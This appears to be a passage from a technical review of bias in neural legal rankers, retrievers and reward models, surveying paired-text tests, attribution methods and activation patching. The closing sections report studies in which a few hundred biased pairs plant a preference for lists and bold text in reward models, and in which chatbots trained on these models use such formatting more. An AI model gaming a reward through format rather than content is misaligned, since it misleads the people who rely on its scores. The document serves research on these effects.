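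Fluency had a smaller but consistent effect. Most of the corrections were minor, and in the 2020 version 3,124 of EPIC's 5,069 samples were neutral. Formality had no consistent effect. T5 scored formal posts higher, while BERT scored informal ones slightly higher, mainly in posts on family and relationships. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that annotators may choose more formal answers, or that pre-training on books and Wikipedia may favour formal text, but they didn't test either explanation.

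*Writing Style Matters* (Cao, 2024), a later study of bi-encoders, found a clearer pattern. The models' preferences differed, but most favoured informal and emotive documents less. Many also tended to favour documents written in the same style as the query, so a tester who uses only formal queries could mistake this tendency for a preference for formal style.

*ABNIRML* tested rankers on pairs of sentences that people had judged to mean the same. Neither sentence in a pair has a special property, so the test only counts how often their scores differ by more than δ. The scores differed by that much in 82% of pairs for the BERT ranker and in up to 94% for other models. Almost any rewording can therefore change a score enough to matter. If a text's score drops after someone deletes a citation, the cause may be the change in wording rather than the loss of the citation.

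### From sixty failures to controlled tests

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, combined paired texts with the kind of reading Savelka and Ashley did. They began by looking for causes in 60 cases where a bi-encoder had retrieved the wrong document, using maps of how much each token contributed to the score. They noted long documents in 33 cases, a failure to recognise the answer in 19, a preference for the query's exact wording in 11, repeated names in 6, and numbers and the position of the answer in 2 each.

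They then built pairs to test most of these suspicions. Their material came from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked individual facts and the sentences that state them. A marked birthplace, for instance, becomes the question "Where was James Paul Maher born?" Since the researchers knew which sentence held the answer, they could vary its surroundings and leave the sentence itself alone:

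- To test position, they put the answer sentence at the beginning or the end of the same document.
- To test length, they used the answer sentence alone or followed it with the rest of the document.
- To test repetition, they added two sentences that repeated the name in the question, or two that didn't.
- To test exact wording, they used the name as it stood in the question ("Seyhun") or a variant ("Houshang Seyhoun").

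Each test had 250 queries. Fayyaz and colleagues didn't use a threshold like δ. They calculated the difference between the two scores for every pair and applied a paired t-test:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

If there were no real preference, 250 pairs would give a value above 1.97 or below −1.97 less than 5% of the time. Two of the retrievers had values of 14.4 and 16.6 for exact wording. The retrievers also favoured short documents, early answers and repeated names.

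A preference for early answers came up in only 2 of the 60 failures but was one of the three strongest preferences in the controlled tests. How often a cue appears among errors depends partly on the collection. If most documents give the answer early, this preference rarely causes a failure. Similarly, a cue that Savelka and Ashley saw in only one or two sentences could be stronger than the ones they saw often.

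*ABNIRML*-style pairs show that a trained model has a preference, but not where it came from. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) addresses that by varying the training data as well. The researchers fine-tuned models on data with the evidence near the beginning, middle or end of documents, or spread evenly. They then moved the relevant passage to ten positions within the same document and kept everything else fixed. Models gave the highest similarity scores when the passage was roughly where the evidence had been in their training data, and scores varied much less with position when that evidence had been spread evenly. This is good evidence that a ranker can learn a preference for certain positions from its training labels, just as one learned to look for the planted "[X]".

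In Fayyaz and colleagues' tests of position, length, repetition and wording, both documents contained the answer, so preferring the shorter one was not in itself a mistake. A user might well prefer it too. The preference becomes a problem when it outweighs the presence of the answer. To test whether this could happen, Fayyaz and colleagues combined several cues in a "foil", a short text without the answer. For a question about the publisher of the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil repeated the title and added that the game had received mixed reviews. The competing document named the publisher, but in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria.

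Eight retrievers chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 8.0% of the time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the same documents, so the answer wasn't hard to find for a model that read them.

These figures describe a worst case. Few real documents name a video game's publisher in the middle of an account of a Nigerian town, and a search engine would rarely have to choose between two such texts. The test is better evidence of what someone could do on purpose than of how often ordinary searches fail. It also doesn't show how much each cue contributed, because the researchers changed them all at once.

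### A smaller t can mean noisier scores

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, used the same kind of pairs to study what happens when a language model rewrites the query before the search. They tested six retrievers on 200 pairs for each of four cues. Simple rewriting reduced the average size of *t* by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02.

However, the scores became more strongly correlated with the position of the answer and with repeated query words. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rewriting had made the scores noisier without making the retrievers less sensitive to those two cues. In the formula, more noise lowers *t* even if the average difference stays the same. With 200 pairs, an average difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, *t* is 3.5. If only the standard deviation doubles, *t* falls to 1.8 and is no longer statistically significant.

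The foil pairs support their conclusion. Simple rewriting raised accuracy from 2.0% to 3.6% for one of the three retrievers they report results for, and left the other two unchanged at 0.0% and 0.8%. Anyone who uses a paired t-test should therefore also report the average difference, and preferably the share of pairs in which the order changed.

### What exists for the legal sentences

We have not yet found a paired-text test of the legal rankers, although Savelka and Ashley's sentences are public and several teams have worked with them. The closest experiments vary something other than the candidate sentence.

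*Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) reports that small changes to the prompt's formatting had a large effect on the value labels GPT-4 assigned to sentences about legal concepts. When Wang and Savelka fine-tuned ModernBERT with special markers around the concept in the source provision, NDCG@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.51. But they trained a separate ranker for each format, so the comparison shows that formatting can affect learning but doesn't test how one ranker scores two versions of a sentence. Wang and Savelka also suggest that large prompted models can tell dense boilerplate from real explanations. A paired-text test would be a good way to check this, because it works for any model that produces a score.

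*Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* (Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues, 2025) predicts that general search models will put sentences that merely cite the regulation at the top, because these resemble the query most. The fine-tuned legal rankers seem to do the opposite. Running the same pairs before and after fine-tuning would test the prediction and show how much of the reversal depends on the form of a citation.

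### A paired-text test for the legal cues

The first step is to choose sentences. *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (2023) counts 1,853 high-value sentences in the dataset, which is plenty, but 402 of them concern the single concept "fermented liquor", and one concept has none. A limit of perhaps ten sentences per concept would keep the result from depending on how judges write about fermented liquor. Each sentence should also go to a ranker that wasn't trained on its concept, as in Savelka and Ashley's own evaluation.

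Almost any rewording can change a ranker's score, so each edit that tests a cue needs a placebo, an edit of similar length that leaves the cue unchanged.

| Cue | Edit | Placebo | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering | Add "(2)" at the start, or delete it where it occurs | Add or delete a short word such as "Moreover," | The number may refer to something elsewhere in the decision |
| Quotation marks | Remove the marks around the concept | Remove the marks around another phrase | It may be less clear where the term begins and ends |
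| Broken ending | Cut the last words so that the sentence stops abruptly | Cut about as many words but leave a complete sentence | The missing words may be part of the explanation |
| Citation | Delete the reference to a case or statute | Delete an equally long phrase with no reference | The reference may tell the reader which sense of the term applies |
| Complicated syntax | Split a long sentence in two | Reword it at the same length but keep it whole | The rankers were trained on single sentences |

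An invented sentence shows how the broken-ending test would work: "A billboard is not an audiovisual work, as the court noted in its earlier order." Cutting the last three words makes it break off at "noted in". Cutting the last four leaves a complete sentence ending in "as the court noted". The two versions differ by one word and a full stop, and both keep the explanation.

Some edits lengthen a sentence much more than others. Wang and Savelka measured an average of 63.6 tokens per sentence, so adding "(2)", which takes about three tokens, lengthens a typical sentence by 5%. A full statutory citation can be ten times as long as "(2)". Without a placebo of the same length, we couldn't tell whether the ranker was responding to the citation or to the added length.

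Before anyone runs the ranker, two people with legal training should check that the edits haven't changed the correct labels, so that nobody can drop a pair because its score is inconvenient. They should see the concept and the source provision, and get the original and edited sentences in random order without knowing which is which. Some sentences should appear twice, unedited. Agreement on the original labels was good but not perfect, so the annotators will sometimes disagree about identical sentences, and the tester needs to know how often. The annotators should also say if they find one version more useful, because the four categories are broad enough that a sentence could lose some value without falling into a lower one.

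Then the ranker scores all the versions. The scores in the next table are invented. They run from 0 to 3, like the expected-value scores of the legal rankers, and δ is 0.05. The effect columns compare each edited version with the original.

| Sentence | Original | With "(2)" | Effect | With "Moreover," | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.12 | −1 | 2.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 2.02 | −1 | 2.10 | −1 |
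| 3 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 0 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 1.52 | −1 | 1.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.49 | −1 | 1.67 | +1 |
| 6 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.10 | 0.85 | −1 | 1.03 | −1 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.82 | +1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Adding "(2)" lowered five scores by more than δ and raised one, so its average effect is (−5 + 1) / 8 = −0.50. The placebo lowered two and raised one, so its average effect is (−2 + 1) / 8 = −0.13. The number itself may explain the difference of about −0.38. Without the placebo, the tester would have attributed the whole −0.50 to the number.

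The sizes of the changes lead to a similar conclusion. On average, a sentence with "(2)" scored 0.12 lower than the same sentence with "Moreover,". The standard error of that average is 0.05, so *t* is about −2.5. With eight sentences, the usual cut-off for the size of *t* is 2.36, so the result just passes.

The result wouldn't pass if the tester also tried the other four cues, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm and the cut-off must be stricter to compensate. The simplest correction, which MacAvaney and colleagues also used, is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five tests, 5% becomes 1%, and the cut-off for eight sentences rises to 3.50. Twenty sentences with the same average and spread would give a *t* of −3.9, well past the stricter cut-off of 2.86 for that sample size. Since the true effect may be smaller than in this example, a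 few hundred sentences would be safer.

Researchers should then repeat the test on several copies of the ranker, each trained with a different random seed. If "(2)" lowers scores in one copy and raises them in another, its effect is an accident of the individual training runs. An effect that appears in every copy more likely comes from the labels.

Removing quotation marks is one way to compare two of the legal rankers on the same pairs. Savelka and Ashley's examples suggest that the concept-and-sentence ranker scores a sentence higher when the concept is in quotation marks. If so, removing those marks should lower the score more than removing the marks around another phrase. The sentence-only ranker isn't given the concept, so the two edits should have more similar effects on its scores.

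The tester can also measure two cues both separately and together by scoring four versions of every sentence: unchanged, with a number, with a broken ending, and with both. If the average scores were 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.2, the number alone would lower the score by 0.2, the broken ending alone by 0.3, and the two together by 0.8. The extra 0.3 would mean that the ranker responds to the combination, perhaps because the two together look like a piece of statute.

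### When an edit changes more than the cue

A ranker may score an edited text lower just because it looks odd. MacAvaney and colleagues acknowledge that their edited texts may not resemble real documents, and a passage with no punctuation and no "the" certainly doesn't. T5's strong response to such passages may be little more than a penalty for broken English. This objection applies less to the legal cues, because numbered items and broken-off fragments already occur in the data.

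Making each edit in both directions also helps. If adding "(2)" to a judge's sentence lowers its score, the number may just look out of place. That explanation is much weaker if deleting "(2)" from a sentence that already had it raises the score, because the edited sentence is then the more ordinary of the two. A further check is to compare unedited sentences that have the same concept, label and length, but only one of which is numbered. A set of nearly 27,000 sentences should contain some of these pairs. They may differ in other ways, but not in the ways that edits introduce, so agreement between the two methods would be fairly convincing.

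Changes of meaning are harder to rule out, since even a tiny edit can change what a text says. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) gives the example of two almost identically worded mathematics problems, one with a flipped inequality sign. In the legal data, though, reversing a sentence's meaning doesn't always change its label. "A billboard is an audiovisual work" and "A billboard is not an audiovisual work" would both help a lawyer if a court had written them. The annotators therefore have to judge whether an edited sentence is still as useful, rather than whether it still means the same.

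A tester can also compare the effect of a change in form with that of a deliberate change in content. "The second count concerns an audiovisual work" is about as short and complete as the billboard sentence, but it explains nothing and should have no value. If that change lowers the score by 0.9 and "(2)" lowers it by 0.1, the ranker has a minor bias toward form. If both changes lower it by about the same amount, the bias is serious. Fayyaz and colleagues made such a comparison by replacing the answer sentence with another sentence about the same subject. In many cases, the retrievers responded less to the loss of the answer than to cues such as length and position.

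## Tracing a score to words and internal components

A paired-text test can only check a cue that someone already suspects. Other techniques start from a score and estimate how much each word contributed to it, or search inside the ranker for the components that produced it. Savelka and Ashley used one of the simplest of these techniques when they plotted the attention weights of their concept-and-sentence ranker.

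### What the attention figure can show

BERT-family rankers process a text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads update every token's vector by mixing in information from the vectors of other tokens. The attention weights, which add up to 1, set the proportions of the mix. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so each sentence produces 144 sets of weights.

Savelka and Ashley's figure shows, for three inputs, how much weight each word has when the ranker updates the special marker at the front. The classifier receives only this marker's final vector, so a word can affect the score only through that vector.

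They reported that all three plots link the concept to its mention in the sentence. The words around "common business purpose", in a sentence about satisfying that requirement, and the quotation marks around "digital musical recording" also had noticeable weight. They took this as support for the cues they had found by reading, but repeated a warning from Jesse Vig, who made the plotting tool, to be very conservative about drawing conclusions from such plots.

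The warning is justified because a weight shows how much of a token's vector goes into the mix, but not whether this raises or lowers the score. After a few layers, the vector at the position of a quotation mark also contains information about the words around it. Punctuation also tends to have high weights anyway. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study of MonoBERT, the name now used for Nogueira and Cho's ranker. In most layers, the special markers and punctuation had a large share of the attention but carried little information about relevance. An attention head seems to put its weight on such tokens by default when a text contains nothing for it to process. The weight on the quotation marks in the legal figure therefore may or may not mean that the ranker used them.

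### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, including how much deleting the word changes the prediction. They compared the attention and deletion rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged about 0.3 for film reviews and 0.1 for newsgroup posts.

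They also looked for very different weights that would produce the same prediction. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight. When they moved that weight to other words, including "was", the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. A reader who saw only the second set of weights would have attributed the prediction to a different word, possibly the wrong one.

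Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the earlier paper's conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They found that the alternative weights did poorly in one of their tests, and so argued that the earlier paper had not shown attention to be useless.

Both papers studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, so their findings may not apply to RoBERTa. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that there is little reason to use attention to find which words mattered most for a prediction, because other methods are designed for that purpose.

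### Dividing a score between two words

The most direct of these methods is to delete a word and see how the score changes. This works poorly when the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a legal ranker scores a sentence that contains the list number "(2)" and the word "means". The scores below are invented, and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
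| Neither | 1.0 |
| "(2)" only | 0.8 |
| "means" only | 2.0 |
| Both | 1.4 |

Deleting "(2)" from the full sentence raises the score by 0.6, and deleting "means" lowers it by 0.6. Deleting both lowers it by 0.4, even though the individual effects sum to zero.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this mismatch. It considers every order in which the words could join the sentence and averages the change that each word makes:

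- "(2)" changes the score by −0.2 if it comes first and by −0.6 if it comes after "means", which averages −0.4.
- "means" changes the score by +1.0 if it comes first and by +0.6 if it comes after "(2)", which averages +0.8.

The two values add up to 0.4, the full difference. For a sentence with *m* tokens, the value of token *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ score(S with i) − score(S) ]

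where the sum runs over every set *S* of other tokens and |S| is the number of tokens in the set. In the example, both fractions are one half. The average sentence in the legal data has about 64 tokens, for which the number of possible sets has 20 digits, so in practice a program scores a sample of them.

Because a Shapley value is an average, the −0.4 for "(2)" doesn't show that the number lowers the score three times as much when "means" is present, which may be what a tester most wants to know. The value also applies to only one sentence. To draw conclusions about the ranker in general, a tester would need the values for list numbers in many sentences.

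### From one score to a ranking

Users see only the order of the texts, so a change in score matters to them only if it changes that order. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) therefore explains whole ranked lists by fitting a simple linear model to the ranker's output on altered versions of the texts. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) instead uses Shapley values, calculated from a measure of the ranking's quality, usually NDCG, rather than from the score.

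Suppose the sentence in the example deserves 3 points and competes with one other sentence, which deserves 1 point and always scores 1.5. NDCG is 1 if the better sentence comes first and 0.80 if it comes second. It comes first only when "means" is present without "(2)". The Shapley values are then −0.10 for "(2)" and +0.10 for "means", so "(2)" exactly cancels the benefit of "means". The drop in the sentence's score from 1.0 to 0.8 no longer counts, because the sentence is in second place either way.

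NDCG requires labels, which can come from annotators or, if there are none, from the ranker's own scores. A negative value means that a word makes the ranking worse if the labels come from annotators, but if they come from the ranker's scores, it means only that the word works against the order the ranker produced, whether or not that order was right. Finding out what a ranker relies on requires labels from its own scores.

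To test RankSHAP, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to rebuild each ranking from the values of its seven most important words, then used Kendall's τ to compare the result with the original. For a BERT ranker and lists of ten MS MARCO passages, RankSHAP reached a τ of 0.59, compared with 0.45 for *RankingSHAP* (2024), a rival Shapley method, and 0.41 for Rank-LIME. A τ of 0.59 means that about 80% of passage pairs were in the original order, whereas guessing would get half of them right. For lists of a hundred, RankSHAP's τ fell to 0.39, or about 70% of pairs. A few words therefore explain a fair amount of a neural ranking, but far from all of it.

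They also showed the values to 30 people and asked them to rank five passages. People who saw RankSHAP's values reached a τ of 0.56, against 0.52 with RankingSHAP and 0.23 with random values. The paper reports a 19.1% lead over the best competing method, but these figures give about 8%.

For the legal cues, the main limitation is the choice of features. Each feature in these experiments was the presence of a word stem, and removing it meant deleting the word from the query and every passage. The method therefore can't assign a share of the credit to a broken-off ending or a complicated sentence structure, because neither is a word. But the formula works for any feature that can be switched on and off. A tester could use numbering, quotation marks and citations as three features and carefully edit each sentence to make the eight versions, which would also avoid the garbled texts that random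 deletion produces.

### Following each word through the model

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, divided a prediction among words without deleting any. DecompX treats every vector inside the model as a sum with one part for each word of the input:

vector of token i = Σ part from input token k, for k from 1 to N

At the start, each token's vector consists only of its own part. Attention then mixes the parts of different tokens in known proportions, and DecompX tracks each part separately. The feed-forward network, the other main component of a layer, is harder to handle because its output isn't proportional to its input. DecompX replaces the network's curved function with a straight line through zero that gives the correct output for the actual input, so the parts still add up to the right total. Finally, the classifier turns the parts of the front marker's vector into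 one positive or negative number for each word and label.

In the legal ranker, "(2)" would receive four numbers, one for each label. A positive number for "no value" and a negative one for "high value" would fit Savelka and Ashley's account. These numbers add up to the classifier's raw outputs. The final score, between 0 and 3, also depends on these numbers but is not their sum.

DecompX did better than earlier methods of the same type and gradient-based methods in standard tests of whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour. Fayyaz and Modarressi later used word-by-word maps of this kind to study failed searches. But DecompX calculates its straight-line approximations with all the words present, so a word's number describes its contribution to that score and doesn't predict what the sentence would score without the word.

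### Copying activations from one run to another

Attribution assigns credit to words but doesn't identify the components that turn them into a score. Researchers find those components with activation patching. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) adapted this method to search. An activation is the output of one component, such as an attention head, during one run of the model.

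One of their examples uses the query "average snowfall nyc" and a sentence about snowfall in New York:

1. They add the meaningless filler "a" to the end of the sentence and run the model. This is the baseline.
2. They add the query word "snowfall" instead, run the model again and save all the activations.
3. They repeat the baseline run but replace one activation with the saved one.

The effect of the replacement is the share of the score difference that it restores:

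effect = (patched score − baseline score) / (score with the extra word − baseline score)

If the baseline scores 2.0, the version with "snowfall" scores 3.0 and the patched run scores 2.6, the effect is 0.6. The component then carries much of the information that the query word has appeared again. Patching changes the component and measures the result, so it provides evidence of cause, which attention weights alone can't.

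The original study traced the signal to four of the 72 attention heads in TAS-B, a small bi-encoder. Two papers have since repeated the experiment. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025) found the same four heads, and *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025) found three of them. But when both groups put the extra word at the beginning of the text instead of the end, the heads no longer raised the score, and in van Marken and Petcu's experiment the heads lowered it. A component's role can evidently depend on where the text is changed, so a similar test of list numbers should try them at both ends of a sentence.

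Savolainen and colleagues also studied document length, a property that doesn't depend on the query. Adding one filler word didn't consistently lower scores, so they doubled each document's length by repeating the word "guantanamo". The effect appeared only at the front marker in the later layers, and no small group of heads accounted for it. However, repeating an unrelated word dozens of times makes a document odd as well as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of oddness.

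They also point out that the formula assumes the added text always moves the score in the same direction. If it raises some scores and lowers others, the results are hard to interpret. This could easily happen with quotation marks, which seem to raise the scores of some sentences and lower those of others.

### Do cross-encoders calculate a kind of BM25?

The legal rankers that receive two texts are cross-encoders. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a ranker. BM25 scores a text by adding up how often each query word occurs in it. Rare words count for more, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long texts usually lose points. Lu and colleagues argue that MiniLM, a 12-layer ranker trained on MS MARCO, scores texts in much the same way but also counts words with similar meanings.

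They used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that holds all other components fixed, so that a change in one component can reach another only directly. This reveals the order in which components pass on information. They worked backwards from the score and found four parts.

| Part of MiniLM | Location | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|
| 13 matching heads | Layers 0 to 8 | Find words in the text that are identical or similar to query words |
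| 2 query heads | Layers 8 and 9 | Spread the results for rare query words to the other query words |
| 4 scoring heads | Layer 10 | Collect the results at the front marker |
| One direction in the word vectors | Before the first layer | Records how rare each word is |

Some of the evidence is strong. Adding "Toronto" to a text about Quebec affected the same scoring heads as adding "Quebec" again, in almost the same proportions. Replacing the output of the matching heads with its average lowered the mean score of texts with an extra query word from 5.1 to −4.4. Editing the stored rarity of a word raised and lowered the scores of texts made up of that word mostly as predicted.

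Lu and colleagues then tried to reproduce MiniLM's scores with a simple linear formula built from these parts. On 12 search datasets, the median correlation with the real scores was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25. A correlation of 0.84 accounts for about 70% of the variation in scores. They suggest that the rest may come from nonlinear effects, from components they didn't study (such as the feed-forward networks), or from other signals (such as world knowledge).

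Their choice of material also favoured the result. They searched for the components with pairs from Chen and colleagues, who had selected the 100 queries for which an extra query word changed the scores most. One would expect to find a word-matching mechanism in such cases. "A semantic form of BM25" therefore describes well how MiniLM matches a query to a text, but does not fully describe how it scores a text.

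### What later studies add

*Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025) blocked the flow of information between parts of MonoBERT's input. Without blocking, the ranker's NDCG@10 was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for a random order. Blocking the flow from the query to the text, or from the text to the query, lowered it only to 0.79 or 0.80. Blocking the flow among the text's own words lowered it to 0.67. The ranker evidently needs to process the text as a whole, which it would have to do both to understand the meaning and to recognise a complicated or unfinished sentence.

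Vast and colleagues (2026) studied MiniLM and two sizes of MonoBERT on MS MARCO and other collections. All three rankers first match identical words, then words with related meanings, and gather the results at the front marker late in processing. The researchers also used a different method, based on gradients, to rank MiniLM's heads by importance, and eight of their top ten were among Lu and colleagues' 13 matching heads. This agreement makes the account of matching considerably more credible.

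In one experiment, Vast and colleagues blocked all direct exchange among the words of the query and the text, in every layer. On MS MARCO data, all three rankers fell to about the level of a random order or below it, but on the other collections, both versions of MonoBERT still did better than random. They presume that some matching still took place through the front marker, but a relevance prior could have the same effect without any matching. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the block in place and swapping the queries. The ranking would get worse if it depended on matching, but not if it came from a prior.

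MiniLM may also treat a text as relevant unless it detects signs that it is not. Several of its heads were more active for non-relevant texts. In a further test, the researchers cut the front marker off from all other tokens and increased the weight it gave to itself, and the predicted relevance rose. The sentence-only ranker is similar in that most of its known cues lower a score. But the test used one query and one unrelated text, and a related experiment showed signs that information was leaking past the blocks. The signs of non-relevance could also be just a lack of matches.

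### Form remains almost unexamined

These studies traced how rankers match a query to a text. Length was the only query-independent property they varied, and none of them set out to test numbering, quotation marks, citations or broken-off endings. In Lu and colleagues' length test, adding random sentences to a text lowered its score, and the effect showed up in the matching heads. Work on large prompted models doesn't test these features of form either. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) uses activation patching, but it varies the role that the prompt assigns to the model, not the form of the candidate text.

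Query matching can't explain the sentence-only ranker's scores, since that ranker receives no query. Some other mechanism must produce them, and the other two legal rankers could contain the same mechanism alongside one for matching. Valentini and colleagues' classifier on frozen vectors can show that a model contains this kind of information, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching could fill much of this gap. A researcher would run the sentence-only ranker on a sentence containing "(2)" and on a version with "(2)" replaced by neutral filler of the same number of tokens, then copy activations from one run to the other. Repeating this for references and broken-off endings would show whether the three cues act through the same components.

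Knowing whether these cues affect the score through the same components would help show whether the ranker's habits are sophisticated features or shortcuts. If numbering, references and broken endings all acted through one small group of attention heads, and those heads also responded to statutory wording without any of these marks, the ranker would seem to have learned something like a general concept of a quoted statute. If each cue affected the score through different heads, the ranker would look more like it had learned separate rules about punctuation and layout.

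## Lists and citations in reward models and AI judges

The legal rankers score sentences that judges have already written. If a ranker places numbered sentences too low, a lawyer may miss a useful one, but judges won't write differently. A reward model does affect what gets written, because training makes a chatbot produce more of the kinds of answers the model scores highly. A mild bias toward lists in the reward model can therefore produce a chatbot that uses lists far too often.

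AI judges are language models that developers prompt to pick the best of several answers. Developers use these choices to compare chatbots and to label answer pairs for training reward models, so a judge's biases can spread to other models.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

The usual formula for turning a difference in scores into a probability of preference is the Bradley-Terry model. To fit it to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, training lowers this loss:

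L = − Σ log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the two answers score equally, 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Suppose a reward model scored answers only by adding a fixed bonus *b* to those with a list. If both answers in a pair have lists, or neither does, they get the same score, so the model learns about lists only from pairs where one answer has a list and the other doesn't. If people preferred the answer with the list in 75% of those pairs, the loss is lowest when σ(b) = 0.75, which makes *b* about 1.1. If they preferred it in all of them, a larger bonus always lowers the loss, and *b* keeps growing until training stops. A real reward model can also use the rest of the text, but a few pairs with a list in only one answer can still have a large effect if no other pairs contradict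 them.

### The same answer with and without a list

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured these preferences with paired texts. They collected answers from seven open chatbots, selected those with a pattern such as a list or bold text, and made a second version of each without the pattern. This gave them 200 pairs per pattern.

They then calculated how often the version with the pattern won, counting ties as half a win. A model unaffected by the pattern should score about 50%. With 200 pairs, chance alone can move the result by about 7 points either way.

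| Model | Lists | Bold text | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 97.0% | 84.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.8% | 99.3% | 75.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 84.0% | 77.5% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as an AI judge | 75.8% | 89.5% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 68.5% | 95.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 50.5% | 98.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 37.5% | 58.0% |

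An answer written as a list may be harder to read once its markers are removed, so the ideal figure for lists may be somewhat above 50%. But all seven models compared the same pairs, and their results for lists range from 50% to 93.5%, so they can't all be close to what readers want.

A model's results for one pattern poorly predict its results for another. ArmoRM, which rates several aspects of an answer separately, was neutral about lists but almost always chose bold text. OffsetBias retrained FsfairX on data meant to remove several other biases, and the retrained model's win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

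Zhang and colleagues also give two examples in which formatting changed which answer GPT-4 preferred. In one, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the second answer but switched to the first after the researchers put parts of it in bold. The researchers consider the second answer slightly more rigorous, but a reader could reasonably disagree, since both answers reach the same result by the same method.

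### A hundred biased pairs

The researchers next tested how little data it takes to create such a preference. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of rated chatbot answers, and deleted the examples that contained the patterns under study. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They did the same with bold text. Finally, they trained a reward model on each mixture.

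If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, the smallest addition was only about 100 pairs.

| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Win rate for lists | Win rate for bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 79.5% | not reported |

The jump from 51% to 71.5% for lists is much too large to be chance. The later increases are smaller and could partly be noise, especially since the paper gives one result per mixture and MacAvaney and colleagues found that the same ranker can vary a lot between training runs.

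Zhang and colleagues conclude that biased data can give a reward model a strong bias even when it makes up less than 1% of the training data. This is true of their setup, but they had deleted the examples with lists, so the added pairs were the only ones that could teach the model anything about lists, and all of them favoured lists. In an ordinary dataset, there are many other pairs where only one answer has a list, and people sometimes preferred the answer without one. A hundred biased pairs would probably have much less effect there.

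### What chatbots learned from the scores

Chatbot training usually aims for a high average score after subtracting a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Zhang and colleagues point out that a chatbot can usually change its format more easily than it can improve its content. They trained chatbots with their reward models to see what happens in practice.

In the first experiment, a chatbot based on Llama 3 wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the chatbot to make the best more likely and the worst less likely, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The chatbot already used lists and bold text often, and it used both more after training, whichever of the four reward models picked the answers.

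One of the four was the reward model without added biased pairs. Its win rate for lists had been only 51%, so a direct preference for lists can hardly explain the increase. Lists may have become more common because they tend to appear in the longer or more detailed answers that the reward model favoured for other reasons. The researchers didn't test this.

The second experiment compared training on one fixed batch of answers with "online" training, in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. The chatbot had weaker formatting habits, and the reward model had both biases. After 20,000 prompts, online DPO had increased the use of lists and bold text about as much as the fixed batch did with 60,000, and the increase continued with further training. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that also scores new answers throughout training, had a stronger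 effect than the fixed batch too. This is probably because a chatbot that starts using more lists produces more answers for the reward model to score highly.

### Why deleting formatted answers was not enough

Zhang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of deleting every pair in which an answer has a list or bold text, which removed 57% of their data. The resulting reward model was almost neutral in the paired test, with win rates of 52.5% for lists and 49% for bold text, compared with 92.5% and 89% without the deletion. But it was worse at its main job, picking the better of two answers. Its accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety.

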